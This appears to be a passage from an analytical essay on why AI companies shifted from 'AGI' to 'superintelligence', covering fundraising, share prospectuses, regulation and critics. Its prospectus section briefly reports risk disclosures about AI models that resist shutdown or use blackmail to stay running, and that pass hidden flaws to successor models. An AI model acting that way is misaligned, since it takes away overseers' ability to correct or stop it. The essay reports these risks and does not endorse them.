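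Toner accepts that "superintelligence" is vague too, but it still describes something far enough beyond existing systems to indicate a direction, as "AGI" did twenty years ago. By the same reasoning, the word will stop being useful as AI improves, and it may already be losing its usefulness. Someone who hears that Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis and that Meta sells a "personal superintelligence" could reasonably believe that superintelligence has arrived. One reader replied to Toner that misleading definitions of ASI were already appearing.

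A careful speaker would give up "AGI" because it is vague, but that is a poor reason to switch to "superintelligence" without defining it. Amodei addresses the vagueness by listing six properties of the AI he has in mind. Zuckerberg has used "superintelligence" in at least three senses in one essay, so his change of term doesn't solve the problem.

### Money and recruits

A grand goal can attract investors and staff, and AGI had attracted both for years. Goertzel wanted the term to bring him money and collaborators. At OpenAI, Sutskever led researchers in chants of "Feel the AGI!", and the head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", according to Goldman. Money can therefore explain the switch to "superintelligence" only if the new term could add to the appeal AGI already had.

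*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory that could explain the change in vocabulary. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so nobody can check the promise and investment can continue for much longer. The vagueness also allows investors with quite different hopes to support the same project. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin recovers less easily from failure, because everyone knows what it was supposed to do.

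If Belsunces Gonçalves's theory is right, AGI becomes less useful for fundraising as it gets closer, because people can begin to compare the promise with real systems. A more distant goal restores the uncertainty. He does not make this argument about the change in vocabulary, but it follows naturally from his theory.

The evidence from OpenAI's fundraising is mixed. In April 2025, three months after Altman turned to superintelligence, the company raised up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, the stated purpose was AGI research. SoftBank's founder, Son, was already talking about ASI, so he was evidently willing to fund either. Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, told Goldman that investors reward results, not vague stories about superintelligence "someday".

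It is harder to tell whether the word "superintelligence" helps companies recruit researchers. Sutskever used it to name a company, and Zuckerberg used it to name a laboratory that he hired well-known people to run. But researchers may join for the salary, the computing power or the colleagues, and the name could make no difference.

### What companies tell shareholders

Share prospectuses are another way to test the idea that companies use big words to attract money. A prospectus is written for investors, but in the United States they can sue over misleading statements in it, so the company has to choose its terms carefully.

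Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build AGI, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The several-page glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has no entry for AGI or superintelligence. It defines AI as technologies that let machines learn, solve complex problems, show creativity and "function with growing autonomy", and a "frontier model" as a leading large language model such as xAI's Grok.

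The company was willing to include grand ideas in the glossary that left out AGI. The glossary defines "Kardashev Type II", a civilisation that uses the entire energy output of its star. It also describes Macrohard, a platform that SpaceX is developing to create "a fully AI-operated software company". Investors can check whether such a company exists, but they could not check whether AGI had been achieved under most definitions of the term.

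The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders wrote in a letter to shareholders that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself". In the risk passages quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic names specific dangers, including models that resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. It also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect.

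In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. So Anthropic is presenting a very large ambition to investors, but it can describe that ambition as a process without saying how intelligent its AI will become.

These filings are evidence against the simplest version of the financial explanation, in which "superintelligence" is the word investors most want to hear. Private fundraising could be different, because a founder can say things in a meeting that a lawyer would remove from a prospectus.

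### Fear and ridicule

In 2025, AI pioneer Andrew Ng and White House AI adviser David Sacks both called AGI overhyped. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but later that year he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

"Superintelligence" was a poor choice of word for a leader who wanted to avoid ridicule or alarm. It suggests an even bolder promise than "AGI", and readers of Bostrom associate it with human extinction. Superintelligence has since become the target of a proposed federal ban.

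Fear better explains the adjectives in "humanist superintelligence" and "personal superintelligence", which both imply that the machine will serve people. Fear may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to use "personal AGI" in a June 2026 plan addressed to the general public, though the company used the more frightening word, "superintelligence", in November, when it wanted governments and competitors to accept limits.

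Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, suspects a different motive. He told Goldman that Altman called the term AGI unhelpful to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models. He compared this to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug. Tegmark is right that a law is hard to apply to something nobody can define, but OpenAI asked for an international inspectorate for superintelligence in 2023 and proposed limits on it in 2026. A company trying to avoid regulation would not normally propose rules for superintelligence unless it expected superintelligence to remain far off.

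### Critics who would drop the goal

For some researchers, replacing one word with another misses the point. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal, and several of their reasons apply equally to superintelligence. They identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. In addition to a false sense of agreement, these include:

- bad science, because an experiment cannot refute a claim about something undefined
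- hidden value judgements, because calling an ability "intelligent" implies that it is worth having
- goals that spread through luck or financial incentives instead of merit
- postponed decisions, when developers call a tool "general" and never settle what it is for
- exclusion of the communities and specialists whom the technology will affect

Some researchers recommend many specific goals in place of a single one, and want more people to help choose them. They warn that without specific goals, developers can exploit a word's different meanings, and outsiders may believe a system has achieved something it has not. Brockman's announcement of the AGI era illustrates this danger, since he left users to decide whether the model he was releasing was an AGI.

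Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, as Google DeepMind's researchers tried to do with their levels of AGI. They admit that this might avoid some of the traps. But they object that a single unifying goal would still crowd out others, and that people attach so many hopes to words such as "intelligence" and "general" that a careful definition will not keep those hopes out. These objections apply more strongly to a whole research field than to one company, which has to concentrate its money on something.

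Other critics deny that AGI would be a milestone. The scientists of the Manhattan Project knew when they had succeeded, because an atomic explosion is impossible to miss and its consequences were immediate. The arrival of AGI might be hard to recognise, and its effects might be slow. Businesses could take decades to reorganise their work around it, as they did with electricity, so its importance would become clear only in hindsight. On this view, a company's declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act differently.

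Until April 2026, Microsoft would have lost valuable rights if OpenAI had validly declared that it had achieved AGI. AI that automates AI research could matter to safety and national security before any effect appeared in economic data.

Belsunces Gonçalves goes furthest, treating AGI as a fiction that helps technology leaders gain money and influence over regulation. His paper interprets selected statements and does not count words or compare companies, so it cannot show how often leaders behave as he describes. It also blurs the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. To show that forecasts of AGI contradict each other, he compares Altman's "few thousand days", which referred to superintelligence, with Amodei's dates for powerful AI. At least one promise can be checked, since Hassabis has given both a demanding definition of AGI and a date.

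### The best reply

The best defence of the leaders' change in vocabulary dates from 2023, before companies sold products as AGI or found the term embarrassing. That year, Sutskever and Leike used "superintelligence" for machines too capable for people to supervise reliably. If a company is trying to build such a machine, calling its goal AGI would understate the danger.

Some critics of the companies agree with part of this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some AI companies are explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that this is dangerous "whatever you call this". He would worry more if the companies used less ambitious language, because the public might conclude that they had given up the ambition.

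The defence works for texts about safety and research, where OpenAI has most often used the word "superintelligence", but it is much weaker for Meta's "personal superintelligence". People can easily check whether Muse has booked the right table or paid the right bill, so such an assistant does not need a name that distinguishes it from AGI.
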